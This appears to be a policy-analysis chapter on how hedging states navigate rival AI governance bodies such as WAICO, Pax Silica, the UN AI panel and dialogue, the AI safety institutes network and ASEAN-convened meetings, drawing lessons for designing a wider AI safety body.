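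These four choices do not establish a rule, but they count against the idea that the powers have already divided the hedgers between them. Membership also splits regions. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, while seven other ASEAN members are in WAICO.

### What makes membership a signal

Observers first notice who sponsors a body. China proposed WAICO and the United States runs Pax Silica, so each gave the other a reason to distrust the members before any state had signed. Several sponsors from different camps would reduce this distrust if they did substantial work on the text. A great power can easily recruit a few friendly governments to co-sponsor its own draft.

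Where a body is based or meets matters for practical as well as symbolic reasons. WAICO's permanent seat is in Shanghai, so Chinese authorities will issue its visas and its staff will live under Chinese law. Pax Silica has held its main meetings in the United States at the State Department's invitation. Either arrangement gives one power influence over who attends, which would limit participation by a delegation from Taiwan in Shanghai or from Iran in the United States.

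A founding list is hard to correct later because the early members shape how observers judge everyone who joins after them. WAICO did comparatively well by bringing in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa on the same day as Russia and Belarus. If the list had included only treaty allies, the next hedger to join would have been in the position of the state with a 0.96 chance of being misread.

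A training programme or a faster customs lane gives an uncommitted state an ordinary reason to join a body. More hedgers then join, so each signature reveals less about a state's allegiance. This works only if every member receives the benefit. If the sponsor hands out chips or investment according to how loyal it thinks each member is, accepting them also signals allegiance. Model testing and access to safety research would be good benefits for an AI safety body to offer, because nearly every government has a use for them.

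Exclusivity conditions have a much stronger effect than any of these, since they force the choice that hedging states want to avoid. They need not appear in the charter. The draft letter would have imposed one by interpretation, and a duty to consult in a trade agreement can have nearly the same effect. A charter can help by stating that membership does not affect a state's right to belong to other organisations. This would not stop Washington or Beijing from applying pressure, but it would stop them from claiming that the body's own rules required exclusivity.

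Duties to deny goods or technology to the rival power probably reveal the most about which side a state has chosen. A state that restricts exports of chips or minerals to China at American request gives up income and invites retaliation. Lim and Cooper's point that acts requiring no sacrifice reveal little implies that such restrictions reveal a good deal. Pax Silica pushes its members to coordinate export controls, though its texts don't require them, while WAICO's published aims include spreading AI technology. An AI safety body could not avoid the problem entirely, because its members might well agree to keep the weights of a dangerous model from recipients they don't trust. A hedging state could accept that duty more easily if it applied to any recipient that failed an agreed security standard, including American and Chinese companies, than if it named a country.

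## Open and invited membership: UN bodies, summits and the network of AI institutes

A hedging government has the least to explain when it becomes a member of a body without having to decide to join. Under universal membership, all 193 UN member states belong automatically. Under open accession, as with WAICO, any state can sign, but each must decide to do so. Under membership by invitation, the existing members choose the new ones.

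In the earlier illustration, a state's signature could raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it leaned towards the sponsor from 30 to 79 percent. Every state belongs to a universal body, whichever way it leans, so membership leaves the estimate at 30 percent. A government's votes and speeches can still reveal its leaning.

UN membership also disposes of the Taiwan problem, in Beijing's favour. Taiwan has no seat, which makes it easy for China to take part.

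One disadvantage of universal membership is delay. In September 2024 UN members promised in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. Consultations began in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and negotiations lasted until August. The panel published its first findings in July 2026, 22 months after the promise. An invited group of ten moved much faster. The US commerce secretary announced a network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, and by November its members had run their first joint test.

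Including every country also weakens what members promise. A majority in the General Assembly can outvote objectors, but a resolution of this kind doesn't bind them, so sponsors usually look for wording that nobody will oppose. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the outcome on AI as a "minimum common denominator".

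### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general runs an open call and proposes a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution limits both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. This is a large omission, since armed forces are among the most likely users of a model that can break into a power grid.

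According to CSIS, many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to shape the panel. The resolution's rules give each side part of what it wanted, because governments may nominate candidates and vote on the list but cannot instruct the panel's members.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They include an Iranian, an Israeli and a Russian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Singapore, India, Brazil and the UAE have one member each. Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, three of Southeast Asia's most important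 hedgers, have none, even though the process was open to everyone.

No government had needed to take a public position on the panel until 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert. Members serve "in a personal capacity", but Ukraine accused the expert of close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

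Although the vote was recorded, it hardly forced hedging states to choose sides. Newsday reported that America's allies voted in favour along with Russia and China, so a yes vote was almost no evidence of a state's alignment. Another 72 states did not vote. Some may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, but delegations also miss UN votes for many routine reasons.

The American position had hardened in the meantime. The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. It could have objected to the AI text in the same way but chose not to.

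The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) about three months later, so most of the 22 months had gone to negotiation and appointments. The panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

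Hedging governments can cite these findings in Washington or Beijing without seeming to repeat the other side's line. But the AI panel's members affirm only "broad" agreement with the text, and neither the UN nor any government has endorsed it. Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard to disown later. The AI panel kept full control of its text, so it lacks that advantage. Its co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

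### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members. All of them could attend, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

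During the preparations, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. China shares the governments' priority, and in February it urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Because most members of a universal body already want capacity-building, China can get much of what it wants from one without controlling it. An AI safety body that let its whole membership set the agenda could easily end up doing mostly training and little safety work.

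*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from UN ODET, reproduces the four areas of emerging agreement listed by the co-chairs, who are from El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs said that AI has great promise but also wide-ranging implications to weigh, that gaps in infrastructure and skills decide who benefits, that human rights matter throughout, especially the protection of children, and that nobody can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would object to these points, and they don't commit anyone to test a model or accept a limit.

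In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talk there abstract. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, have a harder task. They must hold negotiations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the process comes to writing rules. It is also the last session with a firm mandate, because the Assembly will then review whether the dialogue and the panel should continue.

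### Paris and New Delhi

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 combine open and invited membership. The host decides whom to invite, but may invite nearly everyone. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, France's AI minister promised that "everyone will be invited", as the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported. Each government then decides whether to sign the closing declaration, so signing can again become a signal.

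China signed the declaration at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused for different reasons. The British government complained that the text did not address national security enough, while Vice President JD Vance wanted to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity. Many other US allies signed, so a hedging state could do the same without appearing to side with Beijing.

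All three signed the declaration in New Delhi a year later. The National (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had backed it when India announced it on 21 February, and three more countries joined afterwards. The day before the announcement, the head of the American delegation had told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

The declaration's content explains how both could happen. The New Delhi text consists of voluntary principles under seven headings, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and it expressly respects national sovereignty. Fortune (2026) found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. Washington will evidently sign a declaration with a very large group of countries, including China, as long as it creates no institution and no rules. Such a declaration is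 useful to a hedging state that wants to be seen with everyone, but it would be a poor foundation for verification.

### The network of AI institutes

The clearest example of membership by invitation is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government offices that test AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy were possible members at the outset because they had signed an earlier statement in Seoul.

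China attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, but is not in the network. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the US and its allies would probably be reluctant to admit China, and suggests admitting Chinese scientists or university centres as associates or observers. China also had no obvious counterpart to the other members' institutes. It presented one in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted this as a bid for inclusion. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, so the lack of a counterpart can't have been the main obstacle.

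The ten members' joint work is more concrete than anything the universal bodies have produced. Singapore AISI reports that in their pilot test they ran a model on two testing platforms and compared their methods. The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest so far.

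Singapore led the part of the third exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and other models and human reviewers judged whether they had behaved safely. Even on the best combinations of model and risk, only 60 to 70 percent of attempts passed, compared with about 99 percent in an earlier exercise that used conversations. The judging models disagreed with the human reviewers roughly a quarter of the time and were usually more lenient. Britain led a second part, on cyberattacks, in which testers varied settings such as the number of attempts to see how much the scores changed.

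The testers were mainly studying their own methods, and they published the results without naming the models. This made cooperation easier, because no company or government faced a public finding that its product was dangerous. The testing also gave countries without a leading developer real work to do. Kenya wrote tasks and tools for the test and translated material into Kiswahili. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although it remained a member.

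In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlights the dropped word in its headline. The members most likely dropped it because it had become awkward for the American government, though the British announcement does not give this reason. They have continued their work on testing, and in Seoul in July 2026 they presented their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, compare results and bring out everything a model can do, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice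 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Singapore and Kenya, both members of the network, show that a state can accept an invitation without committing to one side. Singapore is a hedger by almost any definition, and Kenya signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) contains no exclusivity condition. Still, an observer who saw only the list of ten members would take the network for a group of America's friends, and a hedger outside it can't change that impression by joining unless the members agree to admit it.

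Leaving China out may also produce rival methods. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026 to launch its own initiative for pooling model tests, and invited organisations worldwide to join. If the two groups' methods diverge, a state that buys models from both sides will have to decide whose results to trust.

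### The American objection and the replies

American officials object to UN governance of AI. At the February vote, their representative spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

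The fullest version came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation to New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance "must be local" because people in different places have different needs. He thought that central control in the name of safety would make tyranny more likely, and that attention to speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He accused the UN dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and compared the possible result to the decades in which governments neglected nuclear power. He proposed instead that countries adopt the best available technology, much of it American, and run it under their own control.

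In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration also complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. According to CSIS, which is blunter than officials on this point, another motive is that Washington would rather set standards by spreading American products than by negotiating.

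The replies mostly concerned who gets a say in AI governance. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, a group of developing countries, asked for rules that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping it, and regretted the call for a vote. Spain said AI creates an interdependence requiring frameworks "that no State can build by itself". At the Security Council in September 2025, China had warned against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. Britain supported the panel but asked its members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

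The charge of overreach is weak when applied to the panel. Its forty scientists may not recommend policies, let alone regulate anything, and a country's right to decide for itself is worth more when it understands what it is deciding. The objection is stronger against what might come later. A dialogue that agrees on "common understandings" could lead to standards, and inspectors, if they followed, would limit what governments and companies may do. Many hedging states are protective of their sovereignty and might quietly agree with Kratsios at that point. The worry about Chinese influence is also reasonable, but staying away makes the problem worse, since CSIS expects China to fill the space that Washington leaves.

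### When one great power stays away

The United States has not fully boycotted the UN bodies so far. It skipped the dialogue's launch in September 2025 and voted against the panel, but it sent an official to Geneva, and two Americans sit on the panel as individuals. A complete boycott is still possible, and hedging states would want to know whether it would leave a universal body dominated by China.

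How much membership reveals about a country's alignment after the United States leaves a body depends mainly on who follows. Suppose that 30 of a body's 100 members lean towards China. If only the United States leaves, those 30 are among 99 members, and membership reveals about as much as before. If 30 American allies also leave, they are 30 of 69, or 43 percent, and the remaining members would have to explain why they stayed. At the February vote, the allies stayed with the panel. The European Union welcomed it in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined, which makes it hard to portray the panel as China's.

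Funding could change this more quietly. Under the resolution, the panel is to be supported from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and President Trump has cut American funding for international bodies. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. If China were paying most of the panel's costs in five years, the panel would look less independent, even with the same 40 seats. Contributions must be made public, so a hedging government could at least see this happening.

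A body can also stay non-aligned but become useless without American cooperation. The scientific panel can work without Washington because it relies mostly on published research. Testing would be much harder, since the leading American models belong to companies subject to American law. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch that their government skipped, so companies may cooperate even when officials will not. But the government can overrule them, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. It later lifted the restriction, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. China would have little reason to admit inspectors from a verification body that could not inspect American data centres.

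Washington has left some room for cooperation. Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, said in June 2026, according to Nextgov, that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not yet decided how to do so. Hedging states face all three problems and would have little trouble explaining to Beijing why they wanted help with them.

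## ASEAN centrality: meetings convened by the smaller states

The United States distrusts the UN's AI bodies, and China is outside the network of AI institutes. Southeast Asian governments have long faced a similar problem in regional diplomacy, and have responded by holding the meetings themselves. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967, now has eleven members. None of them can compel China or the United States to act, but both countries attend summits that an ASEAN member convenes and chairs.

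ASEAN centrality is the principle that ASEAN convenes the region's main meetings and sets their terms. The members wrote it into ASEAN's Charter (2007) as a purpose of the organisation and a duty of the state holding the chair. The claim is fairly modest, since Article 41 makes ASEAN the "primary driving force" only in "regional arrangements that it initiates".

ASEAN's *Outlook on the Indo-Pacific* (2019) applied ASEAN centrality to a larger area. Japan, Australia, India and the United States had been promoting the "Indo-Pacific" as a region, and China suspected a plan to contain it. ASEAN's leaders adopted the name, made centrality the "underlying principle" of cooperation there, and chose to use the meetings ASEAN already ran instead of creating a new institution.

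ASEAN's central role is mostly to decide where other states meet and what they discuss, rather than to lead them toward its own goals. This role doesn't require neutrality, since the Philippines and Thailand are treaty allies of the United States and remain members in good standing. It also differs from mediation, although the Outlook calls ASEAN an "honest broker". Under Article 23 of the Charter, states in a dispute may ask the chair or the secretary-general to mediate. Malaysia's prime minister played a similar role in July 2025, when he hosted ceasefire talks between Thailand and Cambodia. At an ordinary summit with Washington and Beijing, ASEAN does not try to settle their disputes.

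### How ASEAN runs a meeting

The ASEAN chair rotates annually in alphabetical order of the members' English names, so members don't have to campaign for it and outside powers can't easily influence who gets it. The chair hosts two ASEAN summits a year, along with the related summits that outside powers attend. The Philippines held the chair in 2026 and handed it to Singapore in November, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

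The chair also has the most influence over the agenda and the first draft of any statement, and it can add guests. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) reports that the Philippines did so in November by inviting the leaders of Canada and Brazil. However, political scientist Aries Arugay describes an informal norm against using the position to pursue the chair's own national issues (quoted in Cepeda, *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, 2026).

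ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus. In practice, a text passes when no member objects strongly enough to stop it. If the members can't agree, the ASEAN Charter lets their leaders choose another way to decide, but they seldom do. Consensus suits hedging states because they can attend knowing that they won't be committed to anything against their will.

ASEAN also decides which outside states can take part, and with what status. Its foreign ministers can make a state a Dialogue Partner, a Special Observer or a Guest, among other ranks, or invite it to a meeting without any formal status.

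### The East Asia Summit and its entry treaty

ASEAN used this power most effectively in 2005, when it founded the East Asia Summit, an annual meeting of leaders. To join, ASEAN's foreign ministers required outside states to be full dialogue partners, have substantive relations with ASEAN, and accede, or agree to accede, to the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation.

ASEAN's five founders signed the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in 1976. It commits its parties to respect one another's sovereignty, stay out of one another's internal affairs, settle disputes peacefully and renounce the threat or use of force. A 1987 protocol opened it to states outside Southeast Asia. China acceded in October 2003 and attended the first East Asia Summit two years later. The United States acceded in July 2009 and joined the summit in 2011, with Russia.

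Australia met the condition reluctantly. John Howard's government had refused to sign the treaty, partly because it worried about the effect on Australia's alliance with the United States. But it wanted a seat at the summit, and it acceded in December 2005, days before the first one. ASEAN had accepted in an exchange of letters that the treaty would not affect Australia's obligations under other agreements.

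The treaty works well as an entry condition because the smaller states wrote it and it is the same for everyone. States of every leaning have signed it, so signing is almost no evidence of loyalty. When the United States signed six years after China, nobody saw this as a move towards China.

The obligations are also easy to accept because nobody enforces them. The treaty provides for a High Council of ministers to help with disputes, but the parties have never used it. China and the Philippines are both parties, yet in March 2024 a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at a Philippine supply vessel near a disputed shoal. ASEAN's summit chair (2019) described outside interest in acceding as a display of "political will and commitment" to ASEAN's principles.

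### Why both great powers come

The usual explanation for ASEAN's role as convener is that neither China nor the United States will accept the other in that role. China would see a regional security forum run by the United States as containment, and the United States would see a Chinese one as a bid for a sphere of influence. But each would rather attend a forum than leave it to the other. ASEAN is too weak to threaten either, so both can accept its invitation. Amitav Acharya, a scholar of Asian regionalism, made a version of this argument in *The Myth of ASEAN Centrality?* (2017), attributing ASEAN's position more to relations among the outside powers than to any strength of its own.

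The first premise is too broad. Semblen's *Philippines hosts 49th ASEAN Summit in Manila* (2026), a digest of press coverage, records that President Trump went straight from Manila to Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. So an American president will attend a meeting in China if China is only that year's host. The powers object to a rival's permanent control of a body, which helps explain why the United States is absent from WAICO, whose permanent seat is in Shanghai.

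The second premise, that both powers want to take part, is true only some of the time. Trump reached Manila late on the summit's last day. His programme included a special summit with ASEAN and the signing of a trade deal with Thailand, but also a meeting of the Quad, which ASEAN does not run. *ASEAN summit opens as Philippines' parallel security agenda draws scrutiny* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Chinese experts objected to the planned Quad meeting, saying it risked undermining ASEAN centrality. Beijing has its own reasons to defend ASEAN centrality when the alternative is an American group.

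Outside powers give up very little by praising ASEAN's centrality. *The long and winding way to the Indo-Pacific*, published by the Australian think tank ASPI, noted that every state promoting the Indo-Pacific idea acknowledged ASEAN's centrality in words, and argued that ASEAN undermined its own position by avoiding the subject. ASEAN replied with the Outlook. Acharya (2019) called it an "act of diplomatic and political assertion", by which ASEAN refused to let outside powers dominate the discussion. That description is fair, though ASEAN asserted control only over the words and the venue.

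### Where the method has failed

Cambodia chaired the meeting of ASEAN's foreign ministers in Phnom Penh in July 2012. The Philippines wanted the joint statement to mention its standoff with China at Scarborough Shoal, and Vietnam wanted a reference to its own maritime zones. Cambodia, which depended heavily on Chinese aid and investment, refused. For the first time in 45 years, the ministers issued no joint statement. Indonesia's foreign minister then toured the region and got his colleagues to agree on six general principles, which did not mention the shoal. China, which is not a member of ASEAN, needed only one member to object on its behalf, and that year the objecting member also controlled the drafting.

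The code of conduct for the South China Sea is a harder test because ASEAN wants China to accept limits. ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026) dates the negotiations from 2005. In 2023 the two sides promised to finish by the end of 2026, but in November they admitted they would not. The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, reported provisional agreement on about 80 percent of the paragraphs and thought the rest might take five or six months. Galaura's *Chinese premier commits to early conclusion of ‘substantive, effective’ South China Sea* (2026) reports that China's premier promised an early conclusion.

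Counting paragraphs overstates how close the talks are to success. Negotiators have not settled which waters the code covers, how to define its sensitive terms or whether it will be binding, and those points determine whether it limits China at all. Arugay warned in Cepeda's report that a weak code might constrain the Philippines and other claimants without restraining China. An agreement on frontier AI would raise similar questions about which systems it covers and what counts as a violation.

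Consensus has also made it hard for ASEAN to discipline a member, and the Charter has no procedure for expulsion. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and two months later ASEAN's leaders agreed on a five-point plan that began with an end to violence. That October the chair, Brunei, announced that there was no consensus to invite a political representative of Myanmar to the summit, so the junta's leader did not attend. One objection is normally enough to prevent ASEAN from acting, but here the members needed consensus to issue the invitation, so Myanmar could not veto its own exclusion.

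Excluding Myanmar's political representatives from high-level meetings has not stopped the war. ASEAN's leaders also passed over Myanmar for the 2026 chairmanship, but Lazaro said in November that the bombing continued. The leaders nevertheless agreed to a "gradual, progress-based approach" to the representatives' possible return. Myanmar had meanwhile gained a place in another international body by signing the WAICO agreement as a founding member.

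The fourth case is the closest to verifying limits on AI. In December 1995 the states of Southeast Asia signed a treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and it entered into force in 1997. They gave up nuclear weapons and attached a protocol for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States to sign. Each signatory to the protocol would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, or anywhere within the zone.

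The zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, where American and other naval vessels regularly sail. Nuclear powers worried that the protocol would stop them from firing nuclear weapons from those waters, even at targets outside the zone. Negotiators reached a compromise in 2011 and planned a signing ceremony for the same Phnom Penh meeting in July 2012. France, Russia and Britain then proposed reservations, and ASEAN postponed the ceremony. In July 2025 China announced that it was ready to sign, but none of the five nuclear powers had signed by then.

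China would give up less by signing than the others would, since it already has a declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. ASEAN preferred to have all five sign together, though it could have collected signatures one at a time, and this probably contributed to the delay. Still, both great powers accepted a treaty about good conduct within a few years of wanting a summit seat, while three decades of requests did not persuade all five to limit how they might use their nuclear weapons.

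### Process and progress

David Martin Jones and Michael Smith anticipated much of this in *Making Process, Not Progress* (2007), an article in *International Security*. They argued that ASEAN produces meetings and declarations that do little to change how states behave, because its rules of consensus and non-interference protect each government from the others. When ASEAN extends these rules to a wider region, stronger powers can use the process for their own ends. The breakdown in Phnom Penh five years later fits their account closely.

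Acharya defends ASEAN by arguing that the rules themselves matter. In *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001), he argued that decades of consultation had taught ASEAN's members to manage their disputes without going to war. This would be a considerable achievement, since Indonesia and Malaysia had fought an undeclared war only a few years before the organisation began. The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025 weakens the claim, though ASEAN's chair helped arrange a ceasefire.

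The disagreement is about what ASEAN's meetings are supposed to achieve. They have done poorly at restraining China, but for two decades they have done well at bringing rivals together without making the hosts choose between them. No other group in Asia has managed this on terms that small states wrote. That could be enough for an AI safety body that only had to assess risks and discuss standards, but Jones and Smith's criticism applies much more strongly to one that had to enforce limits.

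### What ASEAN has done about AI

ASEAN's voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published in February 2024, is written mainly for companies that design or use AI. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability. It also advises companies on how to assign internal responsibility for AI, set the level of human oversight according to a system's risk, monitor the system in use and communicate with the people it affects. ASEAN added guidance on generative AI in 2025.

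Hedging states easily accepted such a text because it bans nothing, names no supplier and leaves every member free to write stricter laws, as Vietnam has since done. But it requires developers of frontier AI to change almost nothing.

In 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, ASEAN also agreed to set up an AI Safety Network to share research and expertise among its members. Singapore is the only ASEAN state in the ten-member network of AI institutes, so a regional network could pass its methods on to states without their own testing institute, including members of both WAICO and Pax Silica. It can't provide access to unreleased American and Chinese models.

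At the Manila summits in November 2026, Japan announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). India and ASEAN also committed there to the responsible use of AI in disaster management, IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) reports. In the same week, Malaysia called for closer work with China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). ASEAN meets each partner separately, so a member can work on AI safety with Japan at one meeting and propose the same to China at the next.

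The most substantial result was a regional agreement on the digital economy, which ministers signed on 14 November after negotiations that began only in 2023. It is due to take effect after 180 days (Ranosa-Joshi 2026, *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*). The contrast with the South China Sea code suggests that ASEAN can finish difficult texts fairly quickly when every party expects to gain and no great power is negotiating.

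### Eleven members and two AI groups

ASEAN has no common position on the two rival AI groups, and its members have gone different ways.

| Group | ASEAN members |
|---|---|
| WAICO, signed on 16 July 2026 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| WAICO, signed on 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Pax Silica | Philippines, Singapore |
| Neither, as of September 2026 | Thailand, Timor-Leste |

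In *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, Hao (2026) attributes the first five signatures to differing development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships, and sees no clear division into camps. Vietnam signed about two weeks later, which supports that reading because few countries in the region are warier of China. Governments also describe joining differently. The Cambodian state news agency's headline, *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (Agence Kampuchea Presse, 2026), calls the organization an "alliance", a word Indonesia or Malaysia would avoid.

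No ASEAN member is in both groups. The region as a whole has kept ties with both powers, but almost every government in it has chosen just one group, which already satisfies the exclusivity condition in Washington's draft letter. The condition would constrain governments only if a country such as Malaysia also wanted to join Pax Silica.

*ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) argues that Southeast Asia should resist the demand to choose between the two. Its best evidence is commercial. Malaysia's former trade minister said the country's policy of neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. On the Indonesian island of Batam, an Australian company will run a 360-megawatt campus with 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027, while Indonesia provides land and power. Indonesia joined WAICO in July and so far has not lost the American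 chips as a result.

Wong and colleagues describe Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as having "stayed out of the fray", but Malaysia and Indonesia have joined WAICO, China's organisation. They also call Singapore a longtime American ally, although it has no defence treaty with the United States. Neither slip damages their main argument. Correcting the first arguably strengthens it, because a state that has joined China's organisation and still receives American hardware is a better example of hedging than one that has joined nothing.

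The headline's condition, that ASEAN must first "get its act together", is the weaker part of the argument. The proposed remedies are mostly national. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces about 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Coal and gas supply roughly 70 percent of electricity in the region's six largest data-centre markets. Training engineers and building power stations would strengthen each country's bargaining position, but wouldn't give ASEAN's eleven members a common policy. A country can hedge without one, as Malaysia and Indonesia are already doing.

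A common policy would matter more for the rules of a new AI safety body. Under Article 41 of the ASEAN Charter, members are meant to try to develop common positions in external relations. They could jointly state that membership in one AI group does not rule out membership in another. ASEAN itself could also apply to observe WAICO, whose Council may admit intergovernmental organisations. Both steps would need Cambodia and the Philippines to agree, and Phnom Penh showed that this can be difficult.

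### What a wider AI body could copy

The most useful feature to copy from ASEAN is a chair held for a fixed term, in an order nobody can manipulate, by a state with no frontier AI developer of its own. An alphabetical rotation through every country would take well over a century. A group of about ten states could share the task instead, if it included members of WAICO, members of Pax Silica and some states that belong to neither. ASEAN already has that mix, and its East Asia Summit includes both the United States and China, so it could host a first discussion without creating a new institution.

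Singapore's chairmanship in 2027 is an opportunity, but its announced plans focus on spreading AI to small businesses, sharing AI tools and easing cross-border data flows (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore is also in Pax Silica, so Beijing might find an AI safety agenda easier to accept if Singapore drafted it with Malaysia or Indonesia.

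An entry treaty could also work for AI. Members might promise to report serious AI accidents, name an emergency contact, and not punish states for belonging to other AI organisations. The last promise would be the hardest for Washington to make after the draft letter, and the designers might have to drop it. They would also have to offer states something in return for signing. The United States acceded to the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation more than twenty years after it became eligible, when it wanted a larger role in Asian diplomacy.

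ASEAN's flexible ranks would make it easier to involve a power that won't join. The United States could attend as a guest or send technical staff to a working group while refusing to recognise any global authority over AI, much as it sent an official to Geneva.

Requiring consensus reassures hedging states when a body admits members or adopts new obligations, but it should not apply to every decision, because one government could then suppress a test result or block a visit that everyone had already agreed to allow. The Myanmar case suggests instead requiring consensus to stop such steps. The World Trade Organization has used this rule for trade disputes, where a panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The chair should also be unable to withhold a statement that the other members support.

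ASEAN's funding system would suit an AI safety body poorly. Members pay equal shares of the secretariat's budget, which prevents a rich member from buying influence but limits the total to what Laos and Timor-Leste can afford. Testing advanced AI models costs far more than running meetings, so an AI body would need larger payments from richer members, with a cap on any single state's share.

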